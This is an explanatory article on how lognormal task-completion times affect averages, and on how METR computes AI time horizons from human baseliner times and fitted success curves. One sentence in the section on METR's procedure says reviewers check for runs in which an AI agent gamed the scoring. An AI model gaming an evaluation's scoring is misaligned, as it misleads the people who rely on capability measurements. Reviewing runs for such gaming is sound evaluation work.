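# Lognormal task-completion times and the reliability of averages in measuring AI capability

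## What is timed, what is averaged, and the argument against the sample mean

Researchers increasingly measure artificial intelligence in units of time. A conventional benchmark measures the share of test questions that a system answers correctly, which is uninformative once systems answer nearly all of them. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, instead measures how long skilled people need for a range of tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and then estimates the task length at which an AI system's success rate drops to one half. That length is the system's time horizon. The time horizons of the best systems have grown exponentially for years, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development are also getting harder to measure.

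Most people finish a given task within a fairly narrow range of times, but a few take many times longer, so two reasonable averages of the same data can differ by a large factor.

Suppose five programmers finish the same task in 20, 30, 40, 60 and 600 minutes. The arithmetic mean of these observed times, also called the sample mean, is 150 minutes, but four of the five programmers needed less than half of that. The median, or middle value, is 40 minutes. The geometric mean, which is the exponential of the average logarithm, is 61 minutes. The table gives these averages and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, and repeats the calculation with the slowest time changed.

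| Minutes | All five times | Without the 600 | With 1,200 in place of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 150 | 37.5 | 270 |
| Geometric mean | 61 | 35 | 70 |
| Median | 40 | 35 | 40 |
| Standard deviation | 252 | 17 | 520 |

The slowest programmer accounts for 80% of the total time and so largely determines the arithmetic mean. The standard deviation is even more sensitive to that one time because it squares each distance from the mean. The geometric mean is much less sensitive, since doubling one of the five completion times multiplies it by only 1.15.

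### The lognormal distribution

A common model for data like these is the lognormal distribution, in which the natural logarithms of the values follow a normal (bell-curve) distribution. It arises when many independent influences multiply rather than add. For example, a programmer who already knows the relevant library might finish in half the time, while one who misreads the instructions might need three times as long.

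The distribution's two parameters are mu, the mean of the logarithms, and sigma, their standard deviation. About two thirds of all times lie within a factor of exp(sigma) of the median, so when sigma is 1, they lie between 0.37 and 2.7 times the median.

To see where the averages fall, write a completion time as exp(mu + sigma × Z), where Z follows a bell curve centred on zero. Half of the values of Z lie below zero, so half of the times lie below exp(mu), and that is the median. The arithmetic mean is higher. With a sigma of 1, a draw at Z = 1 multiplies the median by 2.72 and an equally likely draw at Z = −1 multiplies it by 0.37, and the average of those two multipliers is 1.54, not 1. Integrating over all values of Z gives the exact result:

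median = exp(mu)

mean = exp(mu + sigma²/2)

The ratio of a lognormal's mean to its median depends only on sigma. The mean is 1.13 times the median when sigma is 0.5, 1.65 times when sigma is 1, and 7.4 times when sigma is 2. The geometric mean of a lognormal equals its median, exp(mu), so the geometric mean of a sample can be used to estimate the median.

For the five programmers, the logarithms have a mean of 4.12 and a standard deviation of 1.34. A lognormal with those parameters has a median of 61 minutes and a mean of 150. Removing the ten-hour programmer lowers the estimated standard deviation of the logarithms to 0.46 and the implied mean time to 39 minutes. In a sample this small, one person can greatly change the estimate of how broad the distribution is.

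### Three quantities that share a name

"Completion time" can refer to the time recorded for a task, the time recorded for one run of an AI agent, or, loosely, an AI system's capability score, which is not recorded with a clock.

The human time of a task is how long it takes a skilled person, and METR uses it as the task's length. To measure it, METR pays people, called baseliners, to attempt tasks under timed conditions. Most are professionals with about five years of relevant experience, but they don't know the project behind each task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the time horizon, compared baseliners with the maintainers of one of METR's own code repositories on real issues from that repository. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a baseliner 81, and across the issues the baseliners were 5 to 18 times slower.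 A task's human time therefore depends on which group of workers is timed. METR's page of published measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelance contractor two hours.

The recorded times also include more than problem-solving. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

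Running time is how long the AI agent works on a task. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go where a person would write it in stages. METR says it does not publish exact running times because they vary greatly with the company serving the model and the software around it. Running times are also not used to calculate the time horizon. METR limits how long an agent may work and how much text it may process, but within those limits a quick success and a slow one count the same.

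The time horizon is a level of difficulty, expressed in human time. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours has a predicted success rate of 50% on tasks that take people two hours, however long the system itself takes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, defines the horizon exactly. For a given AI system and population of tasks, p(t) is the system's expected success rate on tasks whose human time is t. If p(t) falls steadily as t grows, each success rate q corresponds to exactly one human time, which is the system's q time horizon. The horizon is thus a point on a curve that analysts have to estimate from successes and failures. They can't average time horizons across attempts, because an individual attempt doesn't have one.

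### How METR computes a time horizon

METR begins with a fixed set of tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) introduced the current suite, which has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar problems, up from 170 in the original paper. According to a METR research note on modelling choices (2026), 66 are single-step actions that take people seconds; 157 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks; and 5 are research problems from RE-Bench. One of the shortest tasks, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a financial backtesting tool thirty times faster by writing code for a graphics processor.

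To measure human times, METR recruits several people per task, who typically make about four attempts in total by Nguyen and Fithian's count. It pays them bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other baseliners. METR's own staff did the shortest tasks in a purpose-built web application, because the usual setup adds seconds or tens of seconds of overhead.

Only successful attempts count towards a task's length. In the original suite, 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, so this rule discards nearly half of them. Kwa and colleagues defend it partly on the grounds that their payment scheme gave contractors a reason to guess quickly, or to give up and move on to a task where they expected to earn more. They also concede that the rule biases task lengths downwards, most of all on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed.

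METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Kwa and colleagues chose it over the arithmetic mean because the times are roughly lognormal, and they report that it predicts AI performance better. In the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Filan asked Rein, one of Kwa's co-authors, what counts as the time a task takes when people take different amounts of time. Rein answered that some people take much longer than others and that METR does not want them to "totally dominate" the estimate. He also said that failed attempts contain information, and that methods from medical survival analysis could use it if METR had more attempts per task.

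Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks have no usable human times, so METR relies on an expert's value instead. These gaps are concentrated among the long tasks, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The RE-Bench problems are another exception, with a human time set at eight hours because baseliners had eight hours to get the best score they could. METR counts an AI run on these problems as a success if it reaches the average score of people who spent between seven and nine hours.

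The AI systems attempt the same tasks. METR launches six independent runs per task (the original paper used eight) and records each as a pass or fail. If a task has a graded score, METR sets a threshold that represents human performance. Reviewers also check for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring.

Finally METR fits a curve to each system's results. Let t be a task's human time. The predicted chance of success is

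P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^beta)

where h and beta are numbers that METR estimates separately for each AI system. This is the logistic curve, an S-shape that runs from near 1 for very short tasks to near 0 for very long ones when the horizontal axis shows the logarithm of human time. The parameter h sets where the curve falls and beta sets how steeply. METR chooses the pair that makes the observed passes and failures most probable, after giving each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n. A family of 16 similar tasks then counts as much as four unrelated ones.

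The predicted success rate is 50% when (t/h)^beta equals 1, or t = h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The rate is 80% when (t/h)^beta equals one quarter, so the 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/beta). For example, a system with h = 120 minutes and beta = 0.8 has a 50% horizon of two hours, an 80% horizon of 21 minutes, and a predicted success rate of 25% on an eight-hour task. The ratio between these horizons is realistic, because Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to beta between roughly 0.8 and 1.

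The choice of average for human times affects the predicted success rate. If the five programmers' task were in the suite, its length would be 61 minutes by the geometric mean and 150 by the arithmetic mean, and the same curve would predict success rates of 63% and 46% respectively. But METR's method uses logarithms wherever it handles times. The logarithm of a geometric mean is the ordinary average of the logarithms, and if the times are lognormal, those logarithms follow a bell curve, for which an ordinary average is a sound summary. The growth trend is a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the time horizon against each system's release date.

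### The argument against the sample mean

A reader who knows how badly a few long cases can distort an average may well distrust any capability figure that depends on completion times. Spelled out, the reasoning has three premises:

1. Completion times for software and research tasks follow broad lognormal distributions.
2. In a broad lognormal distribution, the sample mean and the sample standard deviation are unstable at the sample sizes available.
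3. Published capability figures are sample means of such times.

From these it follows that the published capability figures are unreliable.

The empirical claim about broad lognormals is ambiguous until someone specifies which times are meant. Times can vary between people doing the same task, between different tasks, and between repeated runs of one agent on the same task. Each kind of variation has its own sigma, and a large sigma for one is not evidence of a large sigma for another. For people attempting the same task, METR estimates a sigma of 0.78, which is lower than the value for the five programmers above.

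The example of the five programmers shows why a sample mean can be unstable, but how much this matters depends on sigma and on the number of observations, and human observations are expensive. Kwa and colleagues drew on just over 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours of work. Because the tasks have to range from seconds to many hours, that total comes to only a handful of attempts per task. An evaluator could not easily collect the hundreds needed to make an unstable mean reliable.

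The third premise most needs checking. METR's procedure, as its papers describe it, takes no arithmetic mean of times. METR takes the geometric mean of human times or uses an expert's estimate instead, and it does not use agents' running times. It does average scores to set the RE-Bench thresholds, and it could average passes and failures to get a success rate, but a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, so no single run can dominate the average as the ten-hour programmer did. METR derives the horizon from a fitted curve.

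The premise is still easy to believe, because "average" is the natural word for any of these summaries. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the discussion site LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) describes METR's human time as "the average time of successful human attempts". Kwa and colleagues use the word the same way. In a side experiment, they timed people on four tasks from another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, whose annotators had expected each to take under 15 minutes. The people took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. A table in the paper lists the geometric mean, 32.9 minutes, under "Average Baseline Time", while the arithmetic mean is 46 minutes.

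If the third premise is false of METR's horizons, the argument fails for them, though they could still be wrong for other reasons. For example, the fitted curve treats task times as exact, but a geometric mean of two or three times has some error and an expert's estimate has more. ErnestScribbler's objection is of this kind, and it does not depend on anyone having used an arithmetic mean. The premise may still be true of other published figures. An evaluator who reports how long agents run, or what a run costs, has a separate set of skewed numbers to summarise and may well use the arithmetic mean.

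## How broad the fitted lognormal distributions are

The argument against the sample mean assumes that completion times follow broad lognormal distributions. The lognormal shape is plausible when a completion time is the product of many independent factors, because its logarithm is then the sum of their logarithms. By the central limit theorem, such a sum roughly follows a normal distribution as long as no single term dominates.

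But the times for the parts of a task also add up, as when a programmer reads the instructions, writes the code and then tests it. If an eight-hour task consisted of eight independent one-hour stages, each with a sigma of 0.78, fast stages would tend to offset slow ones, and the sigma of the total would be only about 0.32. The distribution of the total stays broad only if most of the variation comes from something that affects every stage, such as the programmer's skill or familiarity with the tools. Theory alone therefore doesn't determine how broad the distribution is for long tasks.

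Fitting a distribution to data can show how wide its middle is, but reveals much less about the slow tail. For example, the logarithms of log-logistic times follow a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal curve. If a lognormal and a log-logistic distribution have the same median and a sigma of 0.78, about 1 attempt in 630 takes more than ten times the median under the lognormal, and about 1 in 210 under the log-logistic. An analyst would need well over a thousand attempts to tell the two apart by counting such cases.

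### Several people attempting one task

The most direct measurement comes from a research note that the statistician Alex Barry wrote for METR in March 2026. Barry models each successful attempt as

recorded time = true length × exp(sigma × Z)

where Z is a new draw from a standard bell curve for every attempt, and sigma is the same for all tasks. The true length is unknown, so Barry substitutes the geometric mean of the task's successful times. Only tasks with at least two successful attempts carry any information about sigma. Suppose two people finish a task in 30 and 90 minutes. The geometric mean is 52 minutes, and the two logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.78. That happens to equal Barry's estimate for all the tasks together.

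With a sigma of 0.78, half of all pairs of people have completion times that differ by more than a factor of 2.1 on the same task. The mean is 1.36 times the median, and the slowest tenth of attempts account for 31% of the total time. The distribution is fairly broad, but much narrower than one with a sigma of 2, where the slowest tenth would account for 76%.

METR usually has more than one completion time per task, and the geometric mean of n times is less noisy than a single time, because its logarithm has a variance of 0.78²/n. Barry also estimated the error in METR's expert estimates by comparing them with measured times for tasks that had both. The experts made these estimates before anyone timed the tasks.

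| Quantity | Sigma | 80% of values lie within a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| One successful attempt | 0.78 | 2.7 |
| Geometric mean of two attempts | 0.55 | 2.0 |
| Geometric mean of four attempts | 0.39 | 1.6 |
| One expert estimate | 1.05 | 3.8 |

Barry rounds the factors for single attempts and expert estimates to about 3 and 4.

The sigma of 1.05 measures the error in the experts' estimates, not the variation in people's times, so it is not evidence that completion times are broadly distributed. It may also somewhat overstate the experts' error, because Barry treats the measured times as the truth when they have errors of their own. If each task had two successful attempts, errors in the measured times would account for about 0.3 of the total variance of 1.1, and the experts' own sigma would be about 0.9 unless Barry's model already allows for this.

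However, the comparison covers only tasks that somebody completed. METR often needs an estimate because nobody completed the task, and experts may estimate those tasks less accurately. In the discussion under Moss's reanalysis *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), a commenter who works with METR also recalled hearing that, for some of the tasks with both kinds of time, only 60% of estimates were within a factor of three of the measured average. Barry's sigma would put 70% in that range, and 60% corresponds to a sigma of 1.3.

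### How well the lognormal fits

Barry reports that the model fits the baseliner times reasonably well, with "passable QQ plots" and "no clear heteroskedasticity".

A QQ (quantile-quantile) plot compares data with a theoretical distribution. The analyst takes the logarithm of each time, subtracts the logarithm of the task's geometric mean, and sorts the results from smallest to largest. The plot shows each result against the value expected at that rank under a normal distribution. If the times are lognormal, the points lie close to a straight line, and a plot is passable if they roughly do so. The points at the upper end bend upwards if very slow attempts are more common than a lognormal allows.

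Barry's plots are good evidence about ordinary attempts, but with so few attempts per task, they are poor evidence about the rare, very slow ones that the argument depends on. When a task has two successful attempts, one is always as many times slower than their geometric mean as the other is faster. In the example above, 30 and 90 minutes are each a factor of 1.7 from the geometric mean of 52 minutes. Pairs like this give a symmetric plot even if the slow tail is really much longer than the fast one. An extreme time also pulls the geometric mean towards itself, so a person who takes 25 times as long as the only other baseliner appears in the plot as just 5 times slower than the task's typical time.

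Heteroskedasticity is a change in spread from one part of the data to another, and the concern here is that sigma changes with task length. Everyone has to read the instructions, and that shared overhead should make people's times more alike on short tasks. Independent stages should do the same on long ones. Barry saw no clear pattern, which fits the idea that a person's general speed on the task matters more than either effect. The lack of a pattern also makes a single sigma a reasonable simplification over the range of lengths with repeated attempts.

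Two other figures allow a rough check on the value of 0.78. Thomas Kwa, the lead author of the original time-horizon paper, wrote in a note on its limitations for METR (2026) that using the arithmetic mean of baseliners' times instead of the geometric mean would raise the averages by about 25%. For n lognormal times, the arithmetic mean exceeds the geometric mean by an expected factor of

exp(sigma² × (1 − 1/n) / 2)

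With a sigma of 0.78, this comes to 16% for two attempts, 22% for three and 26% for four. Kwa's figure is therefore about what Barry's sigma implies for tasks with three or four successful attempts. ErnestScribbler puts the spread between people at a factor of 2.3, which corresponds to a sigma of 0.83. All three figures come from METR's baseliners, so another group of programmers might vary by a different amount, but the agreement between them makes a large error in the calculation unlikely.

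The original suite had 286 successful attempts on about 80 tasks, not counting the shortest ones. If the attempts are independent and the lognormal model is correct, that is enough to determine sigma to within about 10%, so sampling error is not the main problem either. But the expected number of attempts in 286 at more than ten times the true length is less than one under the same lognormal and between one and two under the log-logistic, so METR's data can't distinguish between the two distributions.

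### Different tasks

Human times vary far more between tasks than between people doing the same task. METR's tasks take people from about a second to 30 hours, a factor of about 108,000.

The published task counts and time ranges allow a rough estimate of sigma across the suite. Suppose the 66 single-step tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 30 seconds, the 157 HCAST tasks are spread evenly on the same scale from 1 minute to 30 hours, and the 5 RE-Bench problems take 8 hours each. The standard deviation of the logarithms is then about 3.4. These assumptions imply 33 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR counts 31, so they must be roughly right for the longest tasks.

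The suite's task times aren't lognormal, because they include a cluster of tasks that take seconds, a gap, and then a wide band of longer tasks that stops abruptly at 30 hours. On the same assumptions, their arithmetic mean is about 2.9 hours and their geometric mean about 8 minutes, a ratio of 23. In a lognormal distribution with the same sigma, 3.4, that ratio would be more than 300.

Neither average describes the work that programmers do, because METR chose how many tasks of each length to include, partly based on what AI systems could do. Kwa and colleagues wrote the single-step tasks to measure early language models such as GPT-2, which failed at everything longer. If METR dropped those 66 tasks, the suite's geometric mean would rise from 8 to 46 minutes, even though no task would take longer. METR has since more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, from 14 to 31,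 to get tighter estimates for the strongest models. Kwa writes in a note for METR that the organisation mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within one or two years.

The wide range of task lengths helps fit a success curve, which needs both easy and hard tasks, but it doesn't show whether an average of several people's times is stable. The sigma of 3.4 reflects METR's choice of tasks, so it doesn't support the first premise.

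When each task has only one recorded time, differences between the tasks can't be separated from differences between the people who did them. Kwa and colleagues timed people on six SWE-bench tasks, four of which annotators had put in the under-15-minute category. The times for those four, one per task, ranged from 8 to 84 minutes, and their logarithms have a standard deviation of 1.07, which includes both kinds of difference.

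A similar difficulty affects an experiment in the same paper, in which Kwa and colleagues modified a task that involves finding a fact in a folder of documents. They gave the files and folders meaningless names and made the question less specific. The baseliner time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, a factor of 2.2. The changes probably made the task harder for people, but one standard deviation between people is also a factor of 2.2, so chance differences between the baseliners could have produced much of the increase.

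### Slow attempts that never enter the data

Barry's sigma describes only successful attempts by METR's baseliners. Kwa and colleagues report 286 successes out of 558 attempts in one place and out of about 460 in another, so the sigma leaves out between 38% and 49% of attempts.

How much this matters depends on why people failed. Kwa and colleagues mention insufficient expertise, boredom, interruptions and hasty guesses. A random interruption, such as a phone call, can stop fast and slow workers alike, so losing those attempts does little to change the shape of the distribution. Someone who lacked the expertise would probably have needed a very long time, so leaving out that attempt shortens the slow tail. A lucky guess counts as a success and adds an unusually short time.

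Limits on working time also cut off the slow tail. METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task. To see how strong the effect could be, suppose that times for a task are lognormal with a sigma of 1, that anyone still working after eight hours stops, and that the analyst keeps only finished attempts.

| True median | Share who finish | Geometric mean of finished attempts | Sigma of finished attempts |
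|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 98% | 57 minutes | 0.95 |
| 4 hours | 76% | 2.6 hours | 0.73 |
| 8 hours | 50% | 3.6 hours | 0.60 |

If the true sigma for the four-hour task were 1, the recorded times would appear to have a sigma slightly below Barry's 0.78. For the eight-hour task, a reader couldn't tell from the recorded times that half of all people need longer than a working day.

Some attempts drop out of the data well before the eight-hour mark. When Kwa and colleagues fitted their success curve to the baseliners as if they were an AI system, the 50% time horizon was only about 1.5 hours, though one might expect about eight because baseliners could be paid for eight hours. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low and attribute it to the payment scheme, which gave baseliners an incentive to give up early. If the people who gave up were mainly the slow ones, the distortion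 on tasks of an hour or two is larger than it appears in the table.

Barry found no clear change in spread with task length, although lost attempts should make the spread look narrower on longer tasks. This may be because most tasks with several successes are short enough that few slow attempts are missing. Another possibility is that the true spread grows with task length and the missing attempts hide the growth. Outsiders can't easily check, because METR's public data contain the geometric mean for each task but not the individual times, as Moss notes in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*.

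The standard way to include unfinished attempts is to treat them as censored. If a person gives up after three hours, the analyst records that they needed more than three hours, then fits the distribution to finished and unfinished attempts together. Kwa acknowledges in a note for METR that this would lengthen the measured task times, and ErnestScribbler finds that counting failed attempts raises AI systems' time horizons by 28% to 47%. But the usual methods assume that people who stop at three hours would have needed about as much additional time as those who carry on. People who stop because they are stuck would probably have needed more, in which case the corrected distribution is still too narrow.

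The estimate of 0.78 also depends on whom METR recruits. METR tries to match baseliners to suitable tasks, which should make their times more alike than those of programmers in general. The repository maintainers who were 5 to 18 times faster than baseliners had log times between two and nearly four of Barry's standard deviations below a typical baseliner's. If a pool were half contractors and half maintainers working ten times as fast, and each group had a sigma of 0.78, the sigma of the whole pool would be about 1.4. The maintainers' times show that prior knowledge of a codebase can have a larger effect than all the variation among contractors, though they come from only a few issues in a single repository, which is too little data to establish how large this gap usually is.

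There is the least evidence for the longest tasks. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR has far fewer very long tasks than short and medium ones. METR has human baselines for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had them for six of 14 in the original suite. These may all be RE-Bench problems, since the current suite contains five of those and an appendix to the original paper counts six. The listed length of a RE-Bench problem is its time limit, not a measured completion time. If so, METR has not timed any task of eight hours or more from start to finish under its standard conditions, and the sigma of 0.78 comes entirely from shorter tasks.

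## How the sample mean and standard deviation behave

A sample mean behaves very differently when sigma is 0.78, the value for people doing the same task, than when it is 3.4, the value for task lengths in METR's suite.

A lognormal distribution has a finite mean, variance and higher moments, whatever its sigma. By the law of large numbers, the sample mean therefore approaches the true mean as the sample grows. The second premise of the argument against the sample mean can hold only when the sample is too small. Depending on sigma, a sample of ten may be enough, or a sample of 100,000 may be too small.

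### How many observations a mean needs

The useful measure here is the coefficient of variation, C, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. To find C for a lognormal, write a time as exp(mu + sigma × Z), as before. Its square is exp(2mu + 2 × sigma × Z), which is also lognormal, with both parameters doubled. The formula for a lognormal's mean then gives

mean of the squares = exp(2mu + 2 × sigma²)

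square of the mean = exp(2mu + sigma²)

The variance is the first quantity minus the second. Dividing the variance by the square of the mean gives

C² = exp(sigma²) − 1

The variance of an average of n independent times is 1/n of the variance of a single time. The standard error of the sample mean (its standard deviation across repeated samples) is therefore C/√n as a fraction of the true mean, so a standard error of 10% requires 100 × C² observations. The geometric mean is calculated from the average of the logarithms, which has a standard error of sigma/√n. An error of 0.1 in that average changes the geometric mean by about 10%, so the geometric mean needs about 100 × sigma² observations for the same precision.

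| Sigma | Mean / median | C | Share of total time in the longest 10% of cases | Observations for a 10% standard error, arithmetic mean | Observations for a 10% standard error, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 1.36 | 0.92 | 31% | 84 | 61 |
| 1.05 | 1.74 | 1.42 | 41% | 201 | 110 |
| 1.5 | 3.08 | 2.91 | 59% | 849 | 225 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 7.32 | 76% | 5,360 | 400 |
| 3 | 90 | 90 | 96% | 810,000 | 900 |

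To match the precision of the geometric mean, the arithmetic mean needs 38% more observations when sigma is 0.78, 13 times as many when sigma is 2, and 900 times as many when sigma is 3. The first two values are Barry's estimates in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), 0.78 for people doing the same task and 2 for the error in expert estimates. The arithmetic mean estimates the mean and the geometric mean estimates the median, so precision is only one consideration in choosing between them.

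The required sample grows so fast with sigma because the mean depends on increasingly rare cases. In a lognormal distribution, half of the total time comes from cases longer than exp(sigma²) times the median. With a sigma of 0.78, that threshold is 1.8 times the median, and 22% of cases exceed it, so even a sample of ten usually contains a couple of them. With a sigma of 3, the threshold is about 8,100 times the median, and only one case in 741 exceeds it. A sample of 100 then has an 87% chance of including none of the cases that contribute half of the total time.

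### The most likely sample mean

The standard error measures how far sample means scatter, but not whether they usually fall above or below the true mean. Romeo, Da Costa and Bardou derived the most likely value of the sample mean in *Broad distribution effects in sums of lognormal random variables*. These physicists were studying electric currents through very thin insulating barriers. The current depends exponentially on properties of the barrier such as its thickness, so small, normally distributed variations in those properties produce lognormal currents.

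No exact formula exists for the distribution of a sum of lognormal values. For moderate sigma, Romeo and colleagues assume that the sum is itself roughly lognormal and choose the lognormal that has the correct mean and variance. The sample mean of n values has a squared coefficient of variation of C²/n, so the variance of its logarithm must be ln(1 + C²/n). The peak of a lognormal lies below its mean by a factor of exp(1.5 × sigma²), and substituting the new variance for sigma² gives

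most likely sample mean ≈ true mean × (1 + C²/n)^(−3/2)

The size of the correction therefore depends on how n compares with C². When n is much larger than C², the most likely sample mean falls short of the true mean by a fraction of about 1.5 × C²/n. When n is much smaller than C², the most likely sample mean is a small fraction of the true mean. For example, when sigma is 2, the most likely value of a single observation is about 1/400 of the true mean.

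Romeo and colleagues checked the formula by simulating a lognormal with a median of 1 and a sigma of 1.5, for which C² is 8.5. The most likely sample mean rises from 0.11 for a single observation towards the true mean of 3.08 as n grows. The formula is least accurate at n = 4, where it gives 0.56 and is off by 61%. They also derived a second formula for broader distributions, which gives 0.69 at n = 4 and is off by 31%. Both errors are consistent with a simulated value of about 0.90, so the most likely mean of four observations is less than a third of the true mean. For 100 observations the two formulas give 2.7 and 2.5, which are 11% to 20% below the true mean. The first formula is accurate to within about 30% for any sigma up to 1.25, which includes both of Barry's estimates.

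For four people doing the same task, with a sigma of 0.78, the most likely sample mean is about 75% of the true mean. This overstates the typical shortfall, because by the same approximation the median of the sample mean is 91% of the true mean, and about 59% of sample means fall below it. The sample mean is still correct on average at every sample size, because a minority of samples overshoot by enough to offset the rest.

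With a sigma of 3, a small minority of samples overestimate the mean by a large factor. About one in 75 samples of ten cases contains a case longer than 8,100 times the median, which alone makes the sample mean at least nine times the true mean.

More data can at first make the most likely value of the sample mean harder to locate. In Romeo and colleagues' approximation, with a sigma of 1.5, the peak in the distribution of the sample mean gets lower and broader until n reaches about 13, then begins to narrow. The peak broadens at first because averaging a few values mixes the many short times with the occasional long one.

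Romeo and colleagues show that the most likely mean time per task and the most likely rate (tasks per hour, or 1 divided by the mean time in hours) both rise with the sample size, even though a higher mean time always gives a lower rate. With a sigma of 0.78, going from one observation to four raises the most likely mean time by 87% and the most likely rate by 23%. Both rise because the two distributions are skewed, and their peaks move towards their centres as the distributions narrow. The most likely value is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular sample mean is too high or too low.

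### Why the standard deviation is worse

Analysts usually estimate the error of a sample mean from the sample standard deviation. That estimate depends on the squares of the times, and squaring a lognormal time doubles its sigma. When the times have a sigma of 1, their average needs about 170 observations to meet the 10% criterion, while the average of their squares, which have a sigma of 2, needs 5,360.

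The error in the sample variance itself depends on the kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a bell curve, and statisticians usually subtract that 3 to get the excess kurtosis. Owen (2025), in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*, gives the excess kurtosis of a lognormal with a sigma of 1 as 110.93. As a fraction of the true variance, the standard error of the sample variance is approximately

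√((excess kurtosis + 2) / n)

For 100 observations from a lognormal distribution with a sigma of 1, the standard error of the sample variance is 106% of the true variance, compared with 14% for a normal distribution. The standard error of the sample mean is only 13% of the true mean. Estimating the standard deviation to within about 10% requires roughly 2,800 observations. With a sigma of 0.78, the excess kurtosis falls to 28, but estimating the standard deviation still requires about 750 observations, nine times as many as estimating the mean with the same precision.

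There is also a limit on how large a coefficient of variation can appear in a small sample. *Who's important?*, a paper on generating timelines of events, includes a short proof for counts that works for any non-negative numbers. Let n numbers have the sample mean m, so that their sum is n × m. Squaring this sum gives the sum of the squares plus cross terms, none of which is negative. Therefore

sum of squares ≤ n² × m²

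The sample variance, with the usual divisor of n − 1, is (sum of squares − n × m²) / (n − 1). Replacing the sum of squares with its upper limit gives

sample variance ≤ (n² × m² − n × m²) / (n − 1) = n × m²

The sample C is therefore at most √n, as *Who's important?* (2025) concludes. It equals √n only if all but one of the numbers are zero, so for a sample of positive times it is always below √n. *Asymptotic results on the moments of the ratio of the random sum* uses a divisor of n instead, and writes the sample C as √(n × T − 1), where T is the sum of squares divided by the square of the sum. Since T is at most 1, the limit is then √(n − 1).

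The five programmers' times have a sample C of 1.68, and the highest possible C for five numbers is 2.24. The lognormal fitted to their logarithms has a C of 2.23, which five programmers' times could reach only if four of them had finished almost instantly. A lognormal with a sigma of 3 has a C of 90, and a sample needs at least about 8,100 observations to have a C that high. An analyst with 100 observations from that distribution will always calculate a C below 10, and so will underestimate the relative error of the mean by at least a factor of nine.

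The limit also means that the sample C² is too low on average when the distribution is broad, even though the sample variance is correct on average. A very long completion time raises both the variance and the mean, and dividing by the square of the mean cancels much of the increase. *A Scalable Formula for the Moments of a Family of Self-Normalized Statistics* (2025) expresses the average sample C² exactly as an integral, which an analyst can compare with the true value for any assumed distribution. With a sigma of 2 and ten observations, the √n limit alone keeps the average sample C² below 10, less than a fifth of the true value of 53.6.

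### How often confidence intervals miss

Errors in the mean and the standard deviation tend to occur together. If a sample contains no very slow attempts, its mean is too low and its standard deviation is too small, so the confidence interval is centered too low and is too narrow.

Olsson (2005), in *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Log-Normal Distribution*, measured how often this happens. He simulated 1,000 samples at each of several sample sizes from a lognormal with a sigma of 1, and calculated an ordinary 95% confidence interval from each sample's mean and standard deviation. An accurate method would miss the true mean 5% of the time, with about as many intervals too high as too low.

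| Sample size | Intervals containing the true mean | Entirely below it | Entirely above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.0% | 16.8% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 83.6% | 16.4% | 0.0% |
| 30 | 85.6% | 14.0% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 92.1% | 7.6% | 0.3% |
| 500 | 94.0% | 4.9% | 1.1% |

With 30 observations, enough by a common rule of thumb, one ordinary confidence interval in seven misses the true mean, and nearly all of those that miss are too low. Olsson also ran the simulation with sigmas of 0.5 and 2 and found that coverage worsened somewhat as sigma increased.

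In his example with real data, eight of the nine measurements of carbon monoxide near a Californian oil refinery were between 4 and 25, and the other was 170. That one value makes up 56% of the total. The ordinary 95% interval for the mean runs from −6 to 73, although a concentration can't be negative. The interval is symmetric around the sample mean, but most of the uncertainty is on the upper side.

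For larger samples, Owen gives a formula for the coverage error in terms of the kurtosis and the skewness, a measure of how lopsided a distribution is. For a lognormal with a sigma of 1, which has a skewness of 6.18, the formula predicts coverage of 91.2% with 100 observations and 94.2% with 500, close to what Olsson found. With 20 observations it predicts 76%, far below the 88% Olsson found, because the formula is an approximation for large n and 20 is not large for a distribution this skewed. With a sigma of 0.78 it predicts coverage of 93.7% for 100 observations, so the ordinary interval is nearly accurate if the analyst has that many attempts.

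Owen also cites a rule that Boos and Hughes-Oliver derived from simulations. It says that n should be at least (5.66 × skewness)² for a nominal 95% interval to have at least 94% coverage. For a lognormal, this requires about 400 observations when sigma is 0.78, 1,200 when it is 1 and 5.5 million when it is 2. Owen mentions online-commerce data for which the rule requires at least 114,000 observations.

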